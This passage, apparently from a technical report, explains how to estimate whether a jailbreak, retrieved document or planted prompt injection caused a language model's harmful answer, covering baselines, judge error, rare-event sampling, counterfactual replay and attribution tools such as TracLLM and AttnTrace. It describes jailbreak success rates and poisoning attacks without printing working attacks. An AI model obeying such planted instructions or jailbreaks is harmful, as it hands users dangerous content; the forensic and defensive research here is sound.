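If the baseline is an empty prompt, PN equals 1 for any prompt that produced a harmful answer, even a plain request, because a model that receives no request gives no harmful answer. The plain request is a more informative baseline because it keeps what the user wanted and removes only the jailbreak.

For the persistent user, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so p0 is about 0.64. Because p0 is higher than p1, the lower limit on PN is zero. If the draws in those attempts are independent of the draws in the logged run, PN is about 0.36, and the user would probably have obtained the harmful answer without the jailbreak.

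The 5% must be the rate for the request in dispute. If a model always complies with one request in twenty and never with the others, its average rate is also 5%, but repeating the same request 20 times gains nothing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 models under 49 sampler settings. The average success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% in most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests then had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

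In a second experiment, they sent 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. If p1 is 0.88 and p0 is 0.83, PN for a successful jailbreak is between 0.06 and 0.19. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from different judge models and few users of a commercial chatbot can set the temperature to 2. It does suggest that a jailbreak with a high success rate can still be unnecessary for a user who is willing to repeat a plain request many times.

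Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly concerned with unfair comparisons between jailbreaks. The developers of one method reported 89% success against 31% for a rival, but they had allowed their own method 392 answers per request and the rival only one. A request with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so such a comparison doesn't show which jailbreak is better. Unequal numbers of attempts can be correct, however, when the question is what caused one output, if the user made one attempt with the jailbreak and would have made twenty without it. Establishing that requires evidence about the user, which can't be obtained by sampling the model.

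The bounds depend on which wording counts as the plain request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm rate was about one in ten million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. If a jailbreak works 40% of the time, PN is practically 1 when the jailbreak is compared with the original wording, but its lower bound is 0.30 when compared with the rewording. The typical difference is smaller, since this rewording was the worst of 25. An investigator could sample many ordinary wordings and use their average harm rate, which would represent a user who picks one of those wordings at random.

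For a retrieved document, the usual alternatives are no document, a related document and an unrelated one. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested all three on five open models, using 346 harmful questions, each paired with a Wikipedia article that contains all or part of the answer. The table shows the bounds on PN that follow from the results. The "harm" here is an answer that conveys the specific dangerous information in the article.

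| Model | Rate with the article | PN against no document | PN against related documents | PN against random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.9% | 0.66 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 1 | 0.97 to 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3% | 0.85 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.99 to 1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 90.7% | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.79 to 0.90 | 0.99 to 1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 41.0% | 0.75 to 1 | 0.69 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.9% | 0.81 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.97 to 1 |

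The article was probably necessary against every baseline, but it looks most necessary against random documents. This is partly because the researchers told the model to answer only from the documents whenever any were present, so a model given articles about gardening often replied that it could not find the information. Without documents, they told it to use its own knowledge, so that comparison changes the instructions as well as the text. If a real search tool would have found another page on the same subject, the related documents are the most realistic baseline.

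The results also show that monotonicity is a risky assumption for retrieved text. Gemma gave the dangerous information for 25.7% of the questions when it had no documents and 8.7% when it had related ones. The related documents and new instructions together must have prevented a harmful answer for at least 17% of the questions. If some documents prevent harm, PN can be well above the lower bound.

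These ranges are averages over many questions, so they may be wrong for any one of them. The models gave only one answer per question in each condition, at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most likely token. Because nothing was drawn at random, the experiment recorded the result both with and without the jailbreak or document for every question. Counting the questions that got a harmful answer both ways would replace each range with a single figure, but the published averages do not include that count.

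### What counts as the harm

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automated judges label the same answers as safe or unsafe. Overall the judges flagged similar shares, between 14% and 20%, but they disagreed about some kinds of harm. For questions about fraud and scams, LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% of the answers, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. An investigator who relied on ShieldGemma would find almost no harmful answers about fraud in either arm, and so would have almost no data for calculating PN.

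A criterion can also make the opposite error and count harmless answers as harmful. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused came from a published set of supposedly harmful prompts. Some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the companies' policies forbids. Answering these requests is harmless, but counting the answers as harmful raises p0 and makes jailbreaks look less necessary.

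Judges also make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers flagged) × (true rate) + (share of safe answers flagged) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of safe ones. In the jailbreak case, the true rates of 0.40 and 0.002 would appear as 0.372 and 0.022. The lower limit on PN would fall from 0.995 to 0.94, almost entirely because of false alarms in the baseline samples. When the true p0 is tiny, even a good judge can produce more false alarms than there are real harms, so a person should read every baseline output that the judge flags.

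If the judge makes the same errors in both arms, the measured relative risk is always closer to 1 than the true one. But the errors may differ between arms. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges mistake some made-up or confused answers for successful attacks, and certain jailbreaks may produce more of these answers. In their example, two systems are each harmful half the time, but a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly gives rates of 60% and 46%. If this happened with a jailbreak and its baseline, the lower limit would be 0.23 when it should be zero.

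### Why the bounds describe a class of outputs

A limit of 0.995 is an average over all harmful answers that the jailbreak might produce. The log contains one particular text, and it is natural to ask for the PN of that text. Let p1(text) be the probability that the model produces exactly this text when the jailbreak is present. The same counting argument gives:

PN for this text ≥ max(0, 1 − p0/p1(text))

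Here p0 is still the rate of any harmful answer under the baseline. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with length. If each of 300 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the whole text would have a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. A p0 of 0.002 is far larger than that, so the few runs that would have been harmful anyway might include every run that produces this text. The lower limit is therefore zero and the upper limit is 1, so we learn nothing about this text.

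The limit weakens gradually as the description of the output becomes more specific. With p0 at 0.002, it changes as follows:

| Outputs included | Share of runs with the jailbreak | Lower limit on PN |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful answers | 40% | 0.995 |
| Harmful answers that give a particular method | 10% | 0.98 |
| Those that also use an unusual phrase | 1% | 0.80 |
| Those that match in several further details | 0.2% | 0 |

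The investigator can keep the details of the request the same in both arms and measure a p0 that applies to that request. But a detail of the output restricts only the runs with the jailbreak, so the share in the formula shrinks while p0 stays the same.

A useful claim concerns a stated class of outputs, such as "answers to this request that recommend mixing bleach with an acid". If the harm criterion were the exact text, nearly any edit to the prompt would count as a cause. The harm rates do not show whether the logged answer is typical of its class.

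### When no baseline sample is harmful

Suppose that 1,000 baseline samples contain no harmful answer. The estimate of p0 is then zero, which would make PN exactly 1, but the true rate could still be small and positive. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that gives the range of rates consistent with an observed count. If none of n samples is harmful, the upper end of a 95% interval is:

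1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 1,000 samples this is 0.0037, so the investigator can say that the baseline rate is probably below about 0.4%, but not that the harm never happens without the jailbreak.

The lower limit on PN depends on how often the jailbreak works. Suppose 400 of 1,000 samples with the jailbreak are harmful. The lower end of the interval for p1 is about 0.37, so PN is at least 1 − 0.0037/0.37, or about 0.99, with at least 95% confidence. But if only 5 of 1,000 are harmful, the lower end for p1 is about 0.0016. That is below 0.0037, the upper end for p0, so the lower limit on PN is zero, even though every harmful sample was drawn with the jailbreak.

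Showing that PN is above one half requires showing that p0 is less than half of p1. If p1 is known and small, this takes about 7.4/p1 baseline samples with no harmful answers among them. Seventeen samples are enough for a jailbreak that works 40% of the time, but one that works once in 10,000 attempts requires about 74,000.

Models that seem safe often give harmful answers if sampled enough times. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models. When the sampler always took the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figure for Phi-4 rose from 1% to 27%. So p0 may well be positive even when the first few hundred baseline samples are all refusals.

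Angell and colleagues also developed a faster way to estimate such rates, called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make it more willing to answer harmful requests, and then sample from this unsafe version. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated rate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe model]

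If the unsafe model produces a certain answer 100 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. If the original model produces a kind of harmful output that the unsafe model rarely does, the estimate of p0 will usually be too low, and the lower limit on PN too high.

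*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers still rarer outputs, those with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It writes each probability as a product of larger ones, each the chance of moving from one level of a score to the next. It also reports that a common simplification about models' internal activity leads mainly to overestimates for rare events. For PN, overestimating p0 is the safer mistake because it makes the lower limit too low.

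Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed minimum for the rate of harmful answers rather than estimating it. Their algorithm explores the tree of possible answers, starting with branches that seem likely to become harmful, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful texts it reaches. Since the total covers only some of the harmful texts, it can't exceed the true rate. One experiment limited Llama 3.2 3B to about 1,000 tokens of computation. Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, which showed only that the rate was below about 5%. The algorithm proved that the rate was at least 6 in 10 million at a temperature of 0.8. At a temperature of 0.2, the proven minimum was only about 4 in 10 quintillion.

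The guarantee holds only for the stated harm criterion, which in this experiment was whether the answer contained any of three listed words. The algorithm also gives a lower bound on the rate, whereas the lower limit on PN requires an upper bound on p0. A proven minimum for p0 can refute the claim that a model never gives the answer without a jailbreak, but it does not help show that the jailbreak was necessary. A proven minimum would be more useful for p1, in cases where the jailbreak itself rarely works.

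Estimating a very small p0 precisely matters little for a jailbreak that works 40% of the time. If p0 is 1 in 100,000, PN is already at least 0.99997, and a smaller p0 could hardly raise that bound. Precise estimates of very rare harms become important when the suspected input also rarely leads to harm.

### Confidence intervals for PN

In *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025) construct a confidence interval for PN that accounts for both sampling error and the range of values PN could still take without it.

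Let L and U be the estimated lower and upper limits, σ_L and σ_U measures of their sampling variation, and N the total number of samples. The interval runs from L − Cσ_L/√N to U + Cσ_U/√N, cut off at 0 and 1. For 95% confidence, C is the solution of

Φ(C + √N(U − L)/max(σ_L, σ_U)) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the limits are far apart, C is about 1.64 instead of the usual 1.96. The true PN cannot be near both ends at once, so only an error at one end could exclude it. If the limits coincide, C returns to 1.96.

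For the second worked case, with rates of 0.30 and 0.20, 1,000 samples in each arm give an interval of about 0.25 to 1. With 100,000 in each arm, the interval is 0.32 to 1, and no number of samples could raise the lower end above 0.33. For the third case, with rates of 0.90 and 0.60, 1,000 samples in each arm give an interval of about 0.30 to 0.47. This whole interval is below one half, so a modest number of samples would be enough to reject the claim that the document was, more likely than not, necessary.

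The method is less reliable when p1 and p0 are nearly equal. If both are really 0.30, the true lower limit is zero. In about half of tests, p1 will come out higher by chance and the estimated limit will be positive. In the other half, the formula replaces a negative number with zero, so the errors don't cancel. With 1,000 samples in each arm, the estimate is too high by about 0.03 on average. Zhang and colleagues address a more complicated version of this problem, in which the limits are averages over people with different characteristics. They have to assume that few people have characteristics for which the treatment makes almost no difference.

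A bigger mistake is to assume monotonicity and report only an interval around 1 − p0/p1. In simulations where monotonicity did not hold, Zhang and colleagues found that such intervals almost never contained the true PN, while their own interval contained it at least 95% of the time.

They also applied it to a trial of 236 patients who gargled with either licorice or sugar water before having a breathing tube inserted. Some patients who used sugar water had a sore throat an hour and a half after reaching the recovery area. The estimated lower limit on the probability that licorice would have prevented it was 0.73, with an interval of 0.58 to 1, so licorice more likely than not would have prevented it. For sore throats half an hour after arrival, the estimated limit was 0.50, with an interval of 0.30 to 1, which is too wide to tell whether licorice would probably have prevented them.

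An investigator with access to a model can usually collect far more data than such a trial provides. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* calculates that 1,921 experimental and 1,921 observational samples are enough to estimate the limits on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) to within 0.05 in the worst case. PN can require many more because its formula divides by p1. If an input leads to harm in 1 run in 1,000, then 1,921 samples will contain about two harmful answers, which is too few to estimate a ratio.

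## Can replaying the model's random draws settle the question?

Besides drawing fresh samples, an investigator may be able to repeat the original run, because a language model's random draws come from a computer program. If the operator saved the draws that produced the logged answer, the investigator could delete the forum post, rerun the model with the same draws and see whether the answer is still harmful. The probability of necessity (PN) for that run would then be 0 or 1.

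The result of a replay can depend on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, even though this detail has no effect on how often the model produces any given output.

### Running the logged answer again

Pearl's method for working out a counterfactual has three steps:

1. Infer the background factors, here the random draws, from what happened.
2. Change the input.
3. Run the system again with the same background factors.

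Chatzi and colleagues applied this method to language models using a sampler based on the "Gumbel-max trick". For every possible next token, the sampler takes the logarithm of the token's probability and adds a random number, the noise. It then picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the token with the highest value of [log(probability) + noise]

Each token's noise is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. This shape ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its own probability.

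Suppose the assistant's answer about the blocked drain depends entirely on its first token. "Mix" begins the dangerous advice, and "Never" begins a warning. "Mix" has a probability of 0.6 with the forum post and 0.3 without it. Here are two harmful runs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise for "Mix" | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Noise for "Never" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Totals with the post ("Mix", "Never") | −0.31, −0.62 | 0.99, −0.62 |
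| Totals without the post ("Mix", "Never") | −1.00, −0.06 | 0.30, −0.06 |
| First token without the post | "Never" | "Mix" |

The post was necessary in run 1. In run 2 the noise favoured "Mix" so strongly that the post made no difference.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the noise when they need it. The state is only a few integers, so saving it takes much less space than saving the noise for every token in the vocabulary. Saving only the original seed may not be enough, because if the rerun starts partway through an answer, the generator starts again from its first draw and the draws no longer line up with the text.

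In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up haunted by what she has lost. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh random draws, the story diverged within a few words. With the original draws, it matched for another sentence or so before diverging, and Maeve ended the story reunited with her lost love. They also replaced one random token in each of 4,000 answers from two models. On average, the text after the replacement was closer to the original when they reused the draws.

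Replay can show effects that a comparison of groups would miss. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, in which men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and reran the model with the same random draws. Most men's incomes fell or stayed the same when they were changed to women, and most women's incomes rose or stayed the same when they were changed to men.

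Often the investigator has only the text, not the noise that produced it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to work backwards from the text to noise that could have produced it. At each step, the method draws a total for the token that appeared, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts the model's scores to leave the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so an investigator would need to do the rerun with many of them. PN is then the share of harmful runs that turn safe, which is one half in the example above.

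Ravfogel and colleagues kept the prompt but edited GPT2-XL, an older model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They then regenerated 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris, using the noise inferred from those sentences. Of the new sentences, 54.6% put the museum in Rome and 45.4% still put it in Paris. In one, the Louvre's founder also changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. A replay can therefore differ from the original in ways that have little to do with the change being tested.

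*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same technique to generate alternative versions of student writing.

### The same probabilities with different answers

Another common method is inverse transform sampling. The sampler lists the tokens in some order and gives each one a segment of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals the token's probability. It then draws a number u between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains u.

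The order of the list doesn't affect how often each token appears, but it can determine whether the forum post was necessary. The table compares four ways to relate the run that includes the post to the run that omits it.

| Method | When "Mix" appears with the post | When "Mix" appears without the post | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, "Mix" first | u is below 0.6 | u is below 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Most probable token first | u is below 0.6 | u is 0.7 or more | 1 |
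| Gumbel-max | noise for "Mix" minus noise for "Never" is above −0.41 | the same difference is above 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Fresh draws | 60% of the time | 30% of the time, independently | 0.7 |

Under the fixed order, half of the draws that gave "Mix" with the post would still give it without the post. The sampler that sorts by probability changes the order when the post is removed, because "Never" becomes the more probable token and takes the part of the line from 0 to 0.7. Every draw that gave "Mix" with the post was below 0.6, so all of them now give "Never".

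The bounds for these rates are 0.5 and 1, and two ordinary samplers give a PN at each end.

With more than two tokens, different fixed orders can also give different answers. Suppose the assistant can also begin with "Sorry", and the probabilities are as follows.

| First token | With the post | Without the post |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "Mix" | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "Sorry" | 0.2 | 0.1 |

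If "Mix" comes first in the list, PN is 0.5 as before. If the tokens are in the order shown, "Mix" covers the line from 0.2 to 0.8 with the post and from 0.6 to 0.9 without it. A third of the draws that are harmful with the post are still harmful without it, so PN is 0.67.

### Why choose Gumbel-max?

Ravfogel and colleagues accept that the model's probabilities alone cannot identify the counterfactual. They defend Gumbel-max mainly on the grounds that it is simple and has precedent. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described human choices as comparisons between noisy scores, and researchers have used such models since.

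Chatzi and colleagues emphasise a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the model produced token t, and t′ is some other token. Under counterfactual stability, the changed input can turn t into t′ only if

new probability of t′ / old probability of t′ > new probability of t / old probability of t

In their example, the model chose token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4. If a changed input raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, a stable sampler must choose A again, because it would be odd to switch to B when A has become more likely.

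When there are only two tokens, counterfactual stability is equivalent to monotonicity. Deleting the post makes "Never" more likely, so if a stable sampler produced "Never" with the post, it must produce "Never" again without it. The post therefore cannot have prevented a "Mix", and PN takes its lowest possible value. In this simple case, an investigator who adopts Gumbel-max for its stability makes the assumption most favourable to the author of the post.

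In longer answers, the stability assumption applies to each token but not to whether the whole answer is harmful. The captain's tragedy became a happy ending under a sampler that was stable at every step, and an answer could likewise change from harmful to safe or from safe to harmful. Chatzi and colleagues also note that stability is no longer guaranteed with two common settings, top-k and top-p, which restrict the sampler to the most likely tokens. They cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that stability must be justified by knowledge of the particular application and can permit some of the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

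Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects this approach as a general account of counterfactuals. Beckers argues that Gumbel-max instead estimates what the output might have been if the prompt had been different and the output had stayed close to the original. This can help compare two models with fewer samples, but it is a handicap when trying to explain an output by finding a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different output.

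### Should the sampler decide who is responsible?

Two companies could run the same model with the same forum post in the search results, but one company's sampler lists "Mix" first while the other's sorts tokens by probability. Suppose both assistants give the dangerous advice, and u is 0.25 in both logs. Replaying the draw without the post still produces "Mix" at the first company, so the post is not counted as a cause there. At the second company the answer changes, so the post is counted as a cause. Neither company chose its token order with this in mind, and users could not have noticed it.

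One can argue for accepting both results, because a computer is deterministic, the draw was 0.25, and each program would have produced what the replay shows. The gambler's case seems similar, since whether betting heads was necessary depended on the bookmaker's payout rule as well as the odds.

But holding the draw fixed may not reproduce what would actually have happened. Beckers points out that a program may take its seed from something like the time of execution. Without the post, the prompt would have been shorter and might have reached the sampler a moment earlier, with a different seed. The comparison with the bookmaker is also weak. A payout rule determines what the gambler gets for each combination of bet and coin toss, whereas the order of the tokens only labels random numbers. Changing that order doesn't change the system's behaviour for practical purposes.

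Beckers therefore treats sampling as truly random, with the code only approximating an ideal random choice. What would have happened with another prompt is then whatever the model produces when sent that prompt. This gives a PN of 1 − p0, or 0.7 in the example, and it also works for commercial models whose samplers are hidden. However, the approach assumes that nothing about the original draw carries over, and anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept 0.7 over 0.5 or 1.

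Replay's answer can change when an engineer reorders a list, which makes it a poor basis for holding anyone responsible. The bounds stay the same, because they cover every sampler with the same harm rates. Replay is most needed when the bounds are wide, but that is also when its result can depend most on the sampler. In the earlier jailbreak case, PN was at least 0.995, so the jailbreak would be necessary in nearly every harmful run under any sampler.

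### How often could two runs agree?

A rule for pairing the random draws of the actual run with those of the imagined run is called a coupling. The samplers above are different couplings of the same probabilities. How often a coupling can produce the same token in both runs has a known limit, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of probabilities:

TV = half the sum of the differences between each token's two probabilities, ignoring signs

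highest possible rate of agreement = 1 − TV

In the three-token example, the differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so TV is 0.4 and the runs can agree at most 60% of the time. A maximal coupling, which reaches this limit, keeps the original token whenever it is at least as probable under the new input. If the token's probability has fallen, the coupling keeps it with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the old one, and otherwise picks from the tokens that have become more probable. "Mix" fell from 0.6 to 0.3, so the coupling keeps it half the time. For a single harmful token, a maximal coupling always gives the lower limit on PN.

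Reusing the same u usually falls short of the maximum. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, gives an exact formula for a fixed order of tokens:

agreement = sum over all tokens i of max(0, min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) − max(Pᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ₋₁))

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the total probabilities of the first i tokens in the actual run and the imagined run, respectively. Each term is the overlap between a token's two stretches of the line. With the order "Never", "Mix", "Sorry", the overlaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so the runs agree half the time. The loss occurs because changing one token's probability moves the stretches of all the tokens after it.

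Mahale then simulated the problem with made-up probabilities, without using a language model. With 32 tokens and a TV of about 0.18, the runs agreed as follows:

- 82% of the time with maximal coupling
- 41% with shared draws and a fixed order
- 8.6% with shared draws and tokens sorted by probability

Only the first figure holds generally. In further simulations with 32 to 100,000 tokens and the same TV, maximal coupling always gave 82% agreement, while the fixed order gave between 0.4% and 63%. Sorting can do better than a fixed order when a few tokens dominate in both runs, because the two sorted lists are then nearly the same. In one such simulation, sorting gave 77% agreement and the fixed order gave 63%. Mahale withdrew an earlier claim that sorting generally reduces agreement.

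These results raise a concern for real vocabularies, which contain tens of thousands of tokens or more. If a fixed-order sampler can lose nearly all agreement after a modest change in the probabilities, a replay may give a different answer mainly because the stretches moved. An investigator could mistake this for a strong effect of the deleted post. An investigator could also miss a real effect. Mahale shows that a step in an agent's work can matter even when replaying it differently leaves the outcome unchanged, because two of its effects can cancel out.

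Maximal coupling avoids the shifting stretches, but it requires computing both sets of probabilities at every step. It is also the investigator's choice, not a record of what the original sampler would have done. Applied one token at a time, even maximal coupling cannot reliably keep two long texts identical. If TV were only 0.01 at each token, the chance that 300 tokens all agree would be about 5%.

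### Bounds over every coupling in a sequence of decisions

An investigator can calculate the range of answers across all couplings instead of choosing one. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) do this for agents that make a series of decisions in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action in each state leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. They start from one observed path through the states and ask where other actions might have led.

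For a single step with no shared outcomes and no added assumptions, let a be the probability of the result that occurred and b the probability of some other result under the alternative action. The chance that the alternative would have led to that other result lies between

max(0, (b − (1 − a)) / a) and min(1, b / a)

If a is the harm rate with the post (p1) and b is the rate of safe answers without it (1 − p0), these bounds are the same as the earlier bounds on PN.

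In one of the paper's small examples, an observed move had a probability of 0.4. From a different starting state, the agent would have gone to state 0 with probability 0.4 or to state 2 with probability 0.6. Gumbel-max gives single counterfactual probabilities for these outcomes, 0.35 and 0.65, but across all possible couplings each could be anything from 0 to 1.

Lally and colleagues also object that Gumbel-max made state 2 more likely in the imagined move. State 2 was a possible result of the observed move but did not occur, and they argue that this should not raise its probability. They therefore add a rule, counterfactual monotonicity, that failing to see a possible outcome can never raise its counterfactual probability and seeing an outcome can never lower it. This differs from the monotonicity used for PN. Together with counterfactual stability, the rule fixes the two probabilities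 at 0.4 and 0.6.

The assumptions helped less in larger tests, which included grid navigation, aircraft control and sepsis treatment. The average width of the bounds ranged from 0.10 to 0.65 without the assumptions and from 0.08 to 0.55 with them. The widest bounds came from a grid in which the agent's moves had very uncertain results. Wide bounds can also compound over several steps.

Relying on Gumbel-max alone led to worse choices in a test by Lally and colleagues. They used Gumbel-max and the bounds to choose better actions in hindsight, then calculated how those actions would perform under the least favourable coupling. In the sepsis simulation, the actions chosen using the bounds had an average reward of 1,660, compared with −85 for those chosen using Gumbel-max. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the bounds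 to cases where the probabilities themselves are uncertain.

These methods suit systems with a manageable number of states. A language model's next token depends on all the text so far, so two runs that diverge may never return to the same state. For a whole harmful answer, it is simpler to consider every possible way of pairing complete outputs, which again gives the bounds from p1 and p0.

### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

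Token-level replay can also preserve the token an agent chose but not the meaning of that choice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Token-level replay makes "2" more likely because the agent chose it before, even though the choice is now reckless rather than cautious.

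The method from Pona and colleagues compares a chosen feature of the action, such as whether it is courageous. It infers the noise behind the observed feature, works out what that feature would have been in the new situation, and then picks an action that fits. It needs only samples from the model, not its internal probabilities. They tested it on a game about social decisions, short biographies and Reddit comments. Its alternative outputs kept the original meaning more consistently than those from token-level replay.

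For the drain case, the natural feature is the harm criterion itself, whether the answer recommends mixing bleach with an acid. An investigator could then ignore irrelevant differences in wording. But someone still has to decide how the harmfulness of one run relates to that of the other. With a yes-or-no feature, this is the same unknown link between Y₁ and Y₀ as before, so PN can still lie anywhere within the bounds.

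### Why the same run may not repeat

On most servers, a model's probabilities can vary slightly even when it receives the same text, contrary to what we have assumed so far. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, so no random draws were involved, yet the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

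The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The probabilities for one user's answer can therefore change slightly depending on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

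The engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time to process 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvement. The results can still differ on another type of chip or another version of the software.

An investigator who saved every random draw might therefore still fail to reproduce the logged answer, unless the operator also kept the original software and hardware and either fixed the order of additions or recorded the batches. Without the right records, a replay cannot hold all the background factors fixed, because one of them is the number of other people who were using the model when it produced the answer.

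Mahale recommends first replaying the unmodified run to measure how much it varies by itself, and not reporting any effect smaller than that variation. Suppose the investigator replays the drain conversation 100 times with the post still in place, and 10 of the answers are safe. If a single replay without the post then gives a safe answer, the cause may be that same variation and not the deletion.

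## How well can the responsible text or step be found?

The bounds and the replays both need a suspect passage or step to test. The drain case had two suspects, but a search tool can give a model hundreds of passages, and an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in steps) can take a hundred steps before anyone notices a failure. Sampling thousands of answers for each passage or step would take too long, so researchers have developed quicker ways to pick out the most likely suspects. These methods are good at finding text that an attacker planted and much worse at finding the step where an agent went wrong. The investigator still has to measure the suspect's probability of necessity (PN).

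### Finding a passage

When a user asked why cheese was not sticking to a pizza, Google's AI search summary suggested adding glue to the sauce. The advice came from a joke on Reddit that the search had placed in the model's context. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the passages in the context that are responsible for an output like this.

The method builds on older scores. One of them, leave-one-out, removes a passage and measures how far the probability of the logged answer falls:

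score = P(logged answer | all passages) − P(logged answer | all passages except this one)

Another method gives the model a single passage and measures how likely the logged answer becomes. Neither method requires the model to generate new answers, because it can calculate the probability of existing text.

Leave-one-out and single-passage scores can both miss responsible passages. Suppose someone asks when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out, and one passage gives the date while another contains a planted instruction to answer with the same date. Leave-one-out gives both passages a low score because removing either one changes little while the other remains. The single-passage score fails when the answer needs two passages together, such as one stating that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Shapley values, which average a passage's effect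 over many combinations of the others, handle both cases but need far more computation.

TracLLM saves computation by scoring passages in groups. To find the five most important of 200 passages, it divides them into ten groups of 20, keeps the five groups with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats. After about six rounds, each group contains one passage, and the method has scored about 60 groups. To avoid missing important passages, it averages only the largest effects that a passage has across different combinations and takes the highest score from several scoring methods.

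Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on six datasets, six models and 13 kinds of attack. They planted the malicious texts themselves, so they knew which texts TracLLM should find. On one set of questions, TracLLM found 89% of the false passages planted in an attack called PoisonedRAG.

A faster method uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) scores each passage by the attention it receives from the answer's tokens. It averages the weights for only the few tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, since most of the others carry little information. It repeats the calculation on random subsets of the context, because passages that support the same answer divide the attention between them. On the HotpotQA question set, 95% of the passages AttnTrace picked out were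 malicious, and it found 95% of those planted. TracLLM scored 80% on both measures. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, and TracLLM took more than 100.

*PromptLocate*, by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), looks for planted instructions without using the harmful output. It first splits the text into segments wherever the meaning shifts sharply from one word to the next. A detector then prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains an instruction that diverted it. PromptLocate finds the shortest run of segments from the start of the text that triggers the detector, removes the last segment in that run, and repeats the search until the remaining text no longer triggers the detector. Finally, it checks the text after each planted instruction for material that doesn't fit its surroundings.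 Jia and colleagues report accurate results on 11 datasets against eight known attacks and eight designed to evade the method.

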